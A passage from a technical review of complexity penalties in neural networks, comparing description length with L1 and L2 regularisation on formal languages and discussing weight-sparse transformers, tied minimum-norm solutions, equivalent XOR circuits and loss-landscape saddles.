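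| Language | Correct network at the start | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
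| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

The aⁿbⁿ row shows how a network can overfit under L1 and L2. The L1 network encoded the 500 training strings in about 34 fewer bits than the correct network, because it had fit chance patterns in the sample, but its own description was 321 bits longer. The correct network therefore has the shorter total description length. L1 and L2 penalize only the size of the weights, so extra neurons add little to the penalty if their weights are small, even when those weights take many digits to write.

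The networks without a penalty all ended close to their size limit, so their lengths mostly reflect the limit. The L1 and L2 networks for Dyck-1 had no such limit, so they could end up longer than the one with no penalty. On Dyck-2, both penalties gave a larger test gap than the size limit alone.

The description-length results on the first three languages are less surprising than they look, because the starting networks came from earlier searches that also minimized description length. A new search was unlikely to find anything better. The other three languages are a harder test because people had built their starting networks by hand. On these, the search shortened the description by 44% to 55%.

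On Dyck-2 the compressed network lost some accuracy. It took 252 fewer bits to describe and only about 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so its total was lower even though it no longer followed the rule exactly. The loss of accuracy came from the objective rather than from a failure of the search. More data could reverse the result, because the extra encoding bits grow with the number of strings while the 252-bit saving stays fixed. If the extra bits per string stayed the same, the correct network would have the lower total with about 29 times as many strings.

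The compressed Toy English network gave a probability of zero to a symbol that does occur. This makes its true loss infinite, so the reported 2.0% gap understates the problem. Abudy and colleagues replaced zero probabilities with 10⁻¹⁰, which means each such error adds about 33 bits. They made the same correction for most of the L1 and L2 networks, including the L1 network for aⁿbⁿ, whose gap is only 0.2%.

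Small gaps on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ can hide errors because the test weights each string by its probability. A string with n = 50 has a probability below one in 100 million, so a network that miscounts once n reaches 50 would score almost the same as one that never miscounts. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the L1 network made no zero-probability errors and scored nearly as well as the description-length network, so L1 may do well enough on some tasks.

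All of these tasks are small, and the listed settings include only one random seed. Chance is unlikely to explain the large differences on Dyck-2 and Toy English, but it could explain differences of a few tenths of a percent.

### The same test with a fixed architecture

People usually apply L1 and L2 to networks whose architecture doesn't change. Abudy and colleagues therefore repeated the search with mutations that could alter only weights and biases. The test gaps were:

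| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Dyck-2 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Arithmetic | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| Toy English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

On the two simplest languages, the choice of penalty now made almost no difference. Networks with so few weights have little room to memorize chance patterns in the sample. Description length kept its advantage on the larger networks, which have more room. It also no longer harmed the Dyck-2 network, which shrank from 579 to 490 bits without losing accuracy. The earlier loss on Dyck-2 therefore seems to have come from changes to the architecture.

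In a third experiment, gradient descent started from correct networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1. Description length has no usable gradient, so the experiment compared only L1, L2 and no penalty.

| Language | At the start | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every network got slightly worse, and those with a penalty got worse than those without. The reason differs from the one in the genetic searches. Here the penalty pulled useful weights away from their correct values, as weight decay flattened the left arm of |x| in the earlier example. In five of the six runs with a penalty, the network predicted even its training strings worse than the true grammar would, so it was not overfitting. All these runs used λ = 1, and a weaker penalty would presumably have done less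 damage.

The description lengths in this experiment are misleading. For aⁿbⁿ, the weights took 274 bits to encode at the start and 5,854 after training with L1, although the sum of their absolute values fell only from 56.9 to 56.2. Training without a penalty increased the length nearly as much, to 5,524 bits. Gradient descent moves every weight slightly off its round value, and the new values take many more bits to encode.

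### Can a search find the simple network by itself?

A cost function that favours the right network is of limited use if no search can find that network. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had already tested this by evolving networks from random starts. The initial networks had no hidden neurons, so the search had to build any memory they needed. For comparison, the researchers used gradient descent to train standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, some with L1 or L2 penalties.

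With the larger of two training sets, the evolved networks scored 100% on six of eight tasks, and no standard network scored 100% on any. The difference was often small, such as 100% against 99.8% on aⁿbⁿ, but large for binary addition. After training on all pairs of numbers up to 20, the evolved network added 62,500 pairs of larger numbers without a mistake, while the best standard network got 79.4% of the digits right.

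The evolved networks were also small enough for Lan and colleagues to trace by hand. They could prove that the addition network works for numbers of any length, which no finite test can show. However, the evolved networks differed from the standard ones in more than the penalty. The search could also change their architecture and give them activation functions such as rounding down, which makes exact arithmetic easier. Abudy and colleagues later removed this problem by using the same search for every penalty.

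The search failed on Dyck-2. The best evolved network had a total score of 148,497 bits, while a correct network that the researchers built by hand had 147,804, and lower is better. The correct network needs 23 neurons, and half of its memory mechanism may be no better than none, so small improvements don't lead to it. Its lower score on this training set of 20,000 strings fits the estimate above that 500 strings were too few.

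Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether better training could solve the problem for an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common type of recurrent network. They set one LSTM's weights by hand so that it handled aⁿbⁿ for every n, then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best trained network got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right on strings with n up to 1,500. It was trained on strings with n up to 21 and made its first mistake at n = 73.

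The next table compares the total cost of these two networks. The L1 and L2 rows use λ = 0.1.

| Complexity term | Correct network, built by hand | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

L1 and L2 rank the wrong network first by a wide margin. The correct network has weights of 127, which push its S-shaped activation functions to their flat ends and keep the count from decaying. Each of these weights adds 16,129 to the sum of squares but has a short encoding.

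This comparison favours description length somewhat, because the researchers chose 127 over 128 to save bits under their own encoding. They also examined only a small part of the space around each network, and they acknowledge that L1 or L2 could have a better minimum elsewhere. With the weakest L1 penalty, the network with the lowest objective value they found near the correct one still scored 100%, but with λ = 1 it scored 0%.

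### Description length for transformers

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built a description-length objective that gradient descent can minimize. Like Hinton and van Camp's method, it replaces each weight with a bell curve. The penalty is the number of bits needed to specify these curves, starting from a shared mixture of a few bell curves that training also adjusts. Weights that gather around a few common values therefore take few bits to specify.

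They also proved that objectives of this type can be asymptotically optimal. As the transformer's limits on time and memory grow, the minimum of the objective comes within a constant number of bits of the best that any code consisting of a model and its errors could achieve. Training may not find this minimum, though.

The main test was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The transformer had 42 layers and represented each symbol with 128 numbers. It trained on 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, and the test strings had 21 to 40.

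| Starting weights | Cost function | Bits for the model | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Error only | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three models classified every training string correctly. Training with the new objective from random weights improved accuracy on longer strings by only four percentage points, and guessing would give about 50%. The weights set by hand implement a simple procedure that goes through the string and flips a stored answer at each 1. The objective, which training tries to minimise, is more than 3,000 times lower for these weights, but gradient descent did not come close to finding them.

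Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network with 16 hidden neurons, which had to copy four binary inputs to its outputs. Weights set by hand gave a total description length of 99 bits, while the best training run from random weights ended at 337. In the trained network, the shared mixture had collapsed into a single broad bump, so it no longer gave a few particular values a lower penalty. The collapse may also explain the failure on parity, but Shaw and colleagues did not show that preventing it would fix that failure.

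Description length can also be measured after ordinary training. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculated a related quantity from the course of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs. Its correlation with the generalization error was above 0.9. This supports a link between compression and performance on new data in larger networks, but it does not show that adding a description-length penalty to the training loss would improve those networks.

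### Language models with very few connections

The connection count has been easier to apply at a larger scale. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with almost every weight set to zero to make them easier to understand. The models learned to predict Python code, and most had 8 layers and a width of 2,048. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

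Gao and colleagues imposed a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, much like a size limit in genetic programming. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. The model started with all its connections, and they tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training.

The researchers also tried the penalty of Louizos and colleagues, which uses random gates in place of a direct count of connections. On a small language task, it gave a slightly higher error than the hard limit at every level of sparsity. When the penalty was strong, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. The same thing happens in genetic programming when a large penalty per node makes a useless constant score best. To keep the network from doing this, the researchers had to set a minimum for the penalty, which removed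 the reward for deleting more weights once the penalty reached that minimum.

To measure how understandable the models were, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task when the activity of everything else was replaced with its average. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same error on Python code. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

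Sparsity did not remove all the redundancy. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, the researchers still found a few redundant parts. They removed these by hand and rescaled other parts to compensate. Their automatic method could delete parts but not merge them, so, like ordinary pruning, it missed duplicates.

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the error. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and lower error, but it needs more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand.

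A follow-up supports the claim that sparse models are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in one of these models could be explained individually. The fraction was far lower in dense models.

Sparse training can also save computation when the goal is accuracy rather than readable circuits. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studied language models that train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. At the best level of sparsity, sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations in training. The time saved may be smaller. Gao and colleagues explain that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks.

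## Does a penalty leave only one network?

Adding a complexity term to the cost function rules out most of the networks that fit a set of data, but it rarely leaves just one. Some of the networks that tie for the lowest cost differ only in trivial ways, such as the order in which their neurons are listed. Others differ in ways that matter more, either in their internal activity or in their predictions on new data.

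### Equivalent networks with equal penalties

Reordering the neurons in a layer or flipping the signs of a tanh neuron doesn't change the usual penalties, so a penalty can at best narrow the choice to a set of networks that differ only in these ways. A convention, such as sorting the neurons, can then pick one of them.

ReLU networks can also tie in a less trivial way. Theiss and colleagues give two networks for the "tent" function max(0, 1 − |x|), which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1:

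ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(−x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x)

Both networks return 0.5 at x = 0.5, for example. The tent has three kinks, so it needs at least three hidden neurons. Each neuron in one network faces the opposite way from its counterpart in the other, but reversing a neuron doesn't change the absolute value of any weight. The two networks therefore have the same connection count, L1 and L2 penalties, and path norm. They also have the same description length, since a minus sign takes as many bits as a plus sign.

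If weight decay covers the hidden biases, the lowest penalty for the tent is 4 + 4√2, or about 9.66. Both networks reach it after rescaling, and so does any blend of them, such as 30% of one output plus 70% of the other. A blend needs six neurons, so a penalty on the number of neurons rules it out, but that penalty is the same for the two original networks.

A penalty on biases can break other ties. In the identity

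ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 1,

only the right-hand network has an output bias, so penalising that bias favours the left-hand one. Similarly, in the network with a hidden kink from Gegenfurtner and colleagues, three biases equal t, −1 − t and −4 − 2t, and t can be any number from −1 upwards. If the other weights stay fixed, the sum of the squared biases is lowest at t = −1.

### Different functions with equal penalties

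Different functions can also tie under a penalty. Suppose λ is so small that the network fits the data exactly and the penalty only affects which exact fit is chosen. The result is a minimum-norm fit, an exact fit with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all such fits for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and an added straight line. The penalty covers only the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights, not their biases or the line. When a neuron's weights are scaled to minimize its penalty without changing its output, that penalty is twice the change in slope at its kink. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, |x| is the only minimum-norm fit. Its total slope change is 2, compared with 1,602 for the spiked function g from earlier.

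Four data points are enough for a tie. The functions below all pass through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3).

| Function | Kinks | Value at x = 1.5 | Penalty without biases | Penalty with biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.30 |
| 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 7.21 |
| The average of these two | 1, 1.5 and 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 7.26 |

Without a penalty on biases, the slope has to rise from 0 to 2, but where it rises doesn't affect the penalty. Hanin's general rule depends on how the line connecting the data points bends. If it bends in opposite directions at two neighbouring points, every minimum-norm fit is straight between them. If it bends upwards at both, the fit can follow any convex path between them that stays below the connecting line and above the extensions of the lines on either side. There are infinitely many such paths, and some have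 many more kinks than others.

These ties can cause only limited error between the data points. If the true function is never steeper than a slope of L, and m evenly spaced examples cover the interval from 0 to 1, every minimum-norm fit is within 2L/m of the true function on that interval. With 100 examples and a maximum slope of 1, the error is at most 0.02.

*Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) showed that including the biases in the penalty makes the minimum-norm function unique. A kink at position t then adds √(1 + t²) times as much to the penalty as it would without the biases. The graph of this factor curves upwards, so merging two kinks of the same sign into one at their weighted average position lowers the penalty. This is why the function with a single kink has the smallest penalty in the last column of the table.

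They also proved that the unique function has the fewest possible kinks, provided that the connecting line never bends the same way throughout a run of six or more points. Without that condition, the function with the smallest penalty may have more kinks than necessary. How much the penalty favors fewer kinks also depends on where zero is. Moving the four data points 100 units to the right shrinks the advantage of the single kink from 0.09 to less than a millionth, because √(1 + t²) is almost straight that far from zero.

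In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, a network of 200 neurons trained with the full penalty ended with two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Without the penalty on biases, the neurons' kinks were scattered, with a clear extra one at x = 0. When training started from small weights, both versions gave few kinks, which they attribute to gradient descent's tendency to limit the biases. Weight decay still allows any number of copies of a ReLU neuron, so the theorem determines the function but not the network.

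Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, showed that the uniqueness depends on all three assumptions: one input, penalised biases and a free straight line. Without the free line, two data points can produce a tie. Take the inputs −√3 and √3, both with target 1. The constant function ReLU(0·x + 1) fits them, and so does

½·ReLU(½·√3·x + ½) + ½·ReLU(−½·√3·x + ½).

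Both networks have a penalty of 2, but they return 1 and 0.5 at x = 0, and 1 and about 4.6 at x = 10. A larger λ shrinks both functions by the same factor and leaves them tied.

The number of available neurons determines which of the tied functions a network can reach:

| Hidden neurons | Functions with the lowest cost | Networks with the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The constant | One |
| 2 | The constant and the two-armed function | A continuous family for the constant, isolated points for the other |
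| 3 | These two and all their blends | A single connected set |

Kim and colleagues proved that a similar progression occurs for any data when the error is the squared difference. At the smallest width that reaches the lowest possible cost, only finitely many parameter settings are optimal. With n training examples, all the optimal settings form one connected set once the layer has n + 1 neurons, and often with fewer.

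Their proof uses a convex version of the training problem, in which the total of error and penalty for a blend of two solutions is never higher than for the worse of the two. Pilanci and Ergen introduced this version in 2020, and Mishkin and Pilanci used it in 2023 to describe the whole set of optimal solutions. If two optimal networks made different predictions on the training examples, a blend would have a lower total than either, which is impossible because both are optimal. The predictions of optimal networks can therefore differ only on new inputs. The directions of their incoming weights also come from a fixed finite list, and only the amount of each direction can vary.

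With two inputs, ties can occur even with a free line and penalised biases. Kim and colleagues conjecture that randomly drawn data would almost never produce such a tie when the penalty covers every parameter. Hanin's ties are more common, because they require only two neighbouring points at which the connecting line bends the same way.

### The simplest function depends on the language

The choice of building blocks also affects which function is simplest. Both x² and |x| fit the targets 1, 0 and 1 at the inputs −1, 0 and 1. In a genetic programming system with the operators +, −, * and max, x*x has three nodes, while the shortest program for |x|, max(x, 0 − x), has five. If the system also has an absolute-value operator, |x| needs only two nodes. Parsimony pressure therefore favours x² without that operator and |x| with it, and the two functions differ by 6 at x = 3.

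The activation function is part of the language in which a neural network describes a function. Two ReLU neurons can compute |x|, but no finite ReLU network can compute x² exactly, because the graph of x² is curved. If the activation function is z² instead, one neuron can compute x², but no finite network can compute |x| exactly.

Kolmogorov complexity reduces this dependence. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, written in a universal language, meaning one that can express any computation. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that every object s satisfies

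|K_A(s) − K_B(s)| ≤ c.

A program in one language also runs in another if an interpreter comes first, and the interpreter has the same length for every program. Let c be the length in bits of the longer of the two interpreters between languages A and B. If one object is simpler than another by more than 2c bits in language A, it is also simpler in language B. For objects whose complexities differ by millions of bits, the choice between two ordinary languages hardly matters.

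The choice of description language can matter a great deal for small networks. Even a compact interpreter usually takes hundreds of bits, and the correct networks in the formal-language experiments of Abudy and colleagues took only 113 to 967 bits. A universal language can also be designed to favour any particular object. For example, the one-bit program 0 could print that object, while every program that starts with 1 runs as usual.

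The theorem also doesn't apply to codes that aren't universal. The fraction code that Abudy and colleagues used for weights cannot represent √2, although a short program can calculate the digits of √2. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function cannot be used to choose among networks that compute that function, because it is the same for all of them.

### Finding the simplest equivalent can be hard

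Even with a fixed language, finding the simplest equivalent may be impractical or impossible. For programs that can contain loops, no algorithm always finds the shortest equivalent. Such an algorithm would reduce all programs that run forever without any output to the same shortest program, so it could be used to recognise them. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can do this.

Tanh networks with one hidden layer are much easier, since Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm quickly finds the smallest network that computes exactly the same function. Allowing small changes to the parameters makes the problem hard. For tanh networks with one input, one output and one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing each parameter by at most a given distance ε can produce a network whose function needs no more than a given number r of hidden neurons.

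The difficulty comes from deciding which neurons to merge. Suppose four neurons share a bias and have incoming weights of 1.00, 1.08, 1.16 and 1.24, and that ε is 0.05. Two neurons can merge if their weights differ by at most 0.10. Merging the first with the second and the third with the fourth leaves two neurons. But merging the middle two first leaves three, because the outer neurons are too far apart.

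If the neurons differ only in their incoming weights, sorting the weights and grouping them from one end finds the smallest nearby network. If the biases differ too, each neuron can be treated as a point in a plane, with its weight and bias as coordinates, and the task is to cover all the points with as few squares of side 2ε as possible. No known algorithm does this quickly in every case. A fast greedy method can find a smaller nearby network, but not always the smallest.

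NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so the problem may be easy for many actual networks. The problem also covers only networks with similar parameters, so a smaller network that computes almost the same function with very different weights doesn't count.

### Six ways to compute XOR

In September 2026, Theiss and colleagues examined what equivalent networks mean for research on internal activity. Their main example is XOR, here the task of deciding whether two inputs, each −1 or 1, have different signs. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU neurons from random starting weights, without a complexity penalty. The 296 networks that reached a loss below 10⁻¹² fell into six groups.

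The formulas below are scaled-down versions of the six solutions, with u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 and v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. A positive score means the signs differ. The last column gives the lowest weight decay penalty for the hidden neurons, including their biases.

| Solution | Score | Networks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2 | 32 | 7.46 |
| 2 | ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) − 1/√2 | 83 | 4 |
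| 3 | 2·ReLU(−u) − ReLU(√2 − u) + 1/√2 | 25 | 7.46 |
| 4 | ReLU(v + √2) − 2·ReLU(v) − 1/√2 | 34 | 7.46 |
| 5 | −ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) + 1/√2 | 88 | 4 |
| 6 | ReLU(√2 − v) − 2·ReLU(−v) − 1/√2 | 34 | 7.46 |

All six solutions give scores of about 0.71 or −0.71 on the four training inputs. Solutions 1 to 3 equal |u| − 1/√2 everywhere on the square between those inputs and differ only outside it. Solutions 4 to 6 equal 1/√2 − |v| on the square. At its centre, solutions 1 to 3 give −0.71 and solutions 4 to 6 give 0.71. Solutions 2 and 5 would have the same weight decay penalty, which would be lower than that of the other four.

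### Padding can change what the internal activity looks like

Researchers often compare networks with each other or with brains by measuring how similarly each system responds to different inputs. For a pair of inputs, they can multiply each hidden neuron's two outputs and add up the products. The table of these sums for all pairs describes the system's representational geometry. Two systems count as similar if their tables are strongly correlated across pairs of different inputs.

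The next table gives these sums for solutions 1 and 4, with the inputs A = (−1, −1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, 1) and D = (1, 1). The last column is for solution 1 with the idle neuron 0·ReLU(3v + 3√2) added.

| Pair of inputs | Solution 1 | Solution 4 | Solution 1 with an idle neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B and C | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| B and D | 0 | 4 | 36 |
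| C and D | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Correlation with solution 4 | −0.03 | 1 | 0.99 |

The idle neuron raises the correlation from about zero to nearly 1, although the network computes exactly what it did before. If the numbers came from a brain and a model, a researcher might conclude that the two use the same method.

Theiss and colleagues proved that the symmetries they study can change hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling a neuron's pattern of activity, or by undoing one of these changes. ReLU networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in how strongly their hidden activity correlates with a fixed reference. The range of possible correlations widens as neurons are added, until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function.

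If no test input is a weighted average or extrapolation of the others, the limit covers the full range from −1 to 1, so the correlation can come as close as desired to either extreme for any reference. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are enough, which is 44 for ten inputs and 499,499 for a thousand.

When the inputs do depend on each other, ReLU networks cannot match some references. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the reference has similar activity for −1 and 1 but none for 0. No ReLU network can correlate positively with it, because a ReLU neuron that is active at both −1 and 1 is also active at 0, where its output is the average of its outputs at −1 and 1. But if the reference comes from a ReLU network, padding can always bring the correlation close to 1.

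### When the smallest weights fix the geometry

Weight decay can remove this freedom. Theiss and colleagues considered all the networks of a given width that their symmetries connect, and selected those with the smallest sum of squared weights and hidden biases. In these networks, idle neurons and cancelling groups contribute nothing to the hidden activity if the neurons that produce the function's kinks can compute the function without others that only add a straight line. The function x does not meet this condition, because its graph has no kink but computing it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) takes two neurons.

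Each kink then contributes to the geometry in proportion to the size of the change in slope it produces. The only remaining choice is which way the neurons at each kink face. Multiplying a kink's incoming weights and bias by its outgoing weights gives a list of numbers. If the lists for all the kinks are linearly independent, the directions are fixed, and the geometry is the same at every width large enough for the first condition to hold. All six XOR solutions meet both conditions with two neurons, so each has the same geometry at every width from two up.

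The tent function does not meet the second condition because its three lists, (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, −1), add up to zero. With three to five neurons, two different geometries achieve the smallest weights. With six or more, a continuous range of geometries does, because there are enough neurons to blend the two.

With one input and one output, each list has only two entries, so three or more kinks can never meet the condition. The condition is less restrictive for larger networks, and with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, up to 7,850 kinks could meet it. It is also not always necessary. ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) has three kinks but only one geometry, because reversing any of its neurons would lower the slope and no other reversal could raise it again.

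Theiss and colleagues also analysed a rule that minimises the squared hidden activity plus the squared outgoing weights. This rule sometimes has no solution. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 2) is never active on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, so its incoming weights can grow without increasing the total. As its outgoing weight shrinks, the total approaches zero without reaching it.

The uniqueness result covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights are exactly as small as possible for their function. Training with weight decay balances the size of the weights against the error and may stop before the weights are that small, so experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks come close enough.

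### One network, thousands of explanations

Even if a penalty left exactly one network, people could still explain it in different ways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic functions and searched for every explanation that met the usual standards. One of their networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

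Their first method began with circuits, the parts of a network that can do the task alone. The researchers tried every combination of neurons and connections, and 85 of the circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, XOR can mean "A or B, but not both", or "A without B, or B without A", and these descriptions use different intermediate steps. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

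The second method began with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could hold the algorithm's intermediate values. To test a placement, the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with its activity on another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 placements that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

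Increasing the hidden layers from two to five neurons each raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one reading as a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once, up to four, had fewer explanations than those that had to compute only one.

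The totals are high partly because two circuits count as different even if one only adds a harmless connection to the other. But the readings also differ in which algorithm they attribute to the network. The researchers skipped the densest circuits in the larger comparison, so the true totals are higher.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these can be combined with all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least as many.

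In 2026, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examined when equivalent circuits arise in small networks trained on logic tasks. Methods that encourage sparsity, including the L1 penalty, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Larger hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

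Both studies suggest that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. Some neuroscientists expect the same of brains and large networks, and see this as one reason systems trained on hard tasks should resemble each other. Theiss and colleagues object that engineers usually make networks larger as tasks get harder, and the extra neurons can offset this effect by allowing more solutions.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether having several valid explanations is a problem. If an explanation only has to predict a network's behaviour or help someone control it, any that does so may be good enough. Those who want a single explanation could choose the circuit with the fewest parts, but in these experiments that rule did not leave only one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

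Researchers could also set stricter standards for explanations. They could require an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out, which the 85 XOR circuits did not have to do. They could also require it to pass several independent kinds of test. Nobody has shown that such standards would leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe motion in terms of different quantities but make identical predictions.

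## Can redundancy be useful?

Engineers routinely train networks with far more neurons than a task needs. Spare neurons can make training easier, and large networks often predict new data better than small ones. Redundancy can also favour simple functions, because simple functions tend to have more equivalent encodings. In evolved programs, neutral code sometimes helps the search, but programs don't have to grow for this to happen.

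### Spare neurons and saddle points

A network may be large enough to compute a function and still fail to learn it. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change raises the error. It can also slow down near a saddle point, where the slope is zero in every direction but some directions still lead down. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Berfin Şimşek and colleagues count how many minima and saddles padding creates in networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function.

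These saddles come from networks that are too small. Suppose a task needs four neurons, and a three-neuron network has reached a point where the slope of the error is zero. Splitting one of its neurons gives a four-neuron network with the same function, and the slope is still zero, because a small change to either copy has the same effect as some small change to the original neuron. Adding an idle neuron usually doesn't keep the slope at zero, since changing its outgoing weight can reduce the error.

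Each such point in a network of r neurons becomes a set of flat pieces in the parameter space of a network with h neurons. The number of pieces is the number of ways to assign h neurons to r roles so that every role is filled:

G(r, h) = rʰ − C(r, 1)·(r − 1)ʰ + C(r, 2)·(r − 2)ʰ − …

For example, G(3, 5) = 3⁵ − 3·2⁵ + 3·1⁵ = 150.

The count of zero-error minima also includes pieces with idle neurons or cancelling groups. If the task needs four neurons and the network has five, 240 pieces have a split neuron and 120 have an idle one, for a total of 360. The table compares the two counts for this task, assuming that each smaller network has only one point with zero slope, apart from reorderings.

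| Neurons in the network | Saddle pieces | Pieces of minima | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 24 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 181 | 360 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 603 | 3,720 | 0.16 |
| 45 | | | Below 0.000003 |

Harder tasks need more spare neurons before the minima outnumber the saddles. If a task needs 30 neurons and the network has 31, the saddles inherited from 29-neuron networks alone outnumber the minima by 6.6 to 1. With 300 neurons, all the inherited saddles together total less than 0.004% of the number of minima. Adding hidden layers magnifies the imbalance in either direction, so with three layers like the 31-neuron one, the ratio of 6.6 becomes about 290.

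Şimşek and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a network with four hidden neurons. From 50 random starts, networks with five neurons only sometimes reached zero error, while those with 45 always did. The counts are consistent with this result but can't fully explain it, because minima already outnumber saddles by two to one at a width of five. The pieces being counted also differ in dimension, and their number is a poor guide to how often gradient descent comes near them. At least one of the failed runs ended in a local minimum rather than at a saddle.

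Zhao and colleagues note that some of the redundancy in a network slows training, because symmetries create plateaus and saddles. In experiments they review, removing the reordering and rescaling symmetries made the error fall more steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones.

### Does reordering make a network simpler or easier to train?

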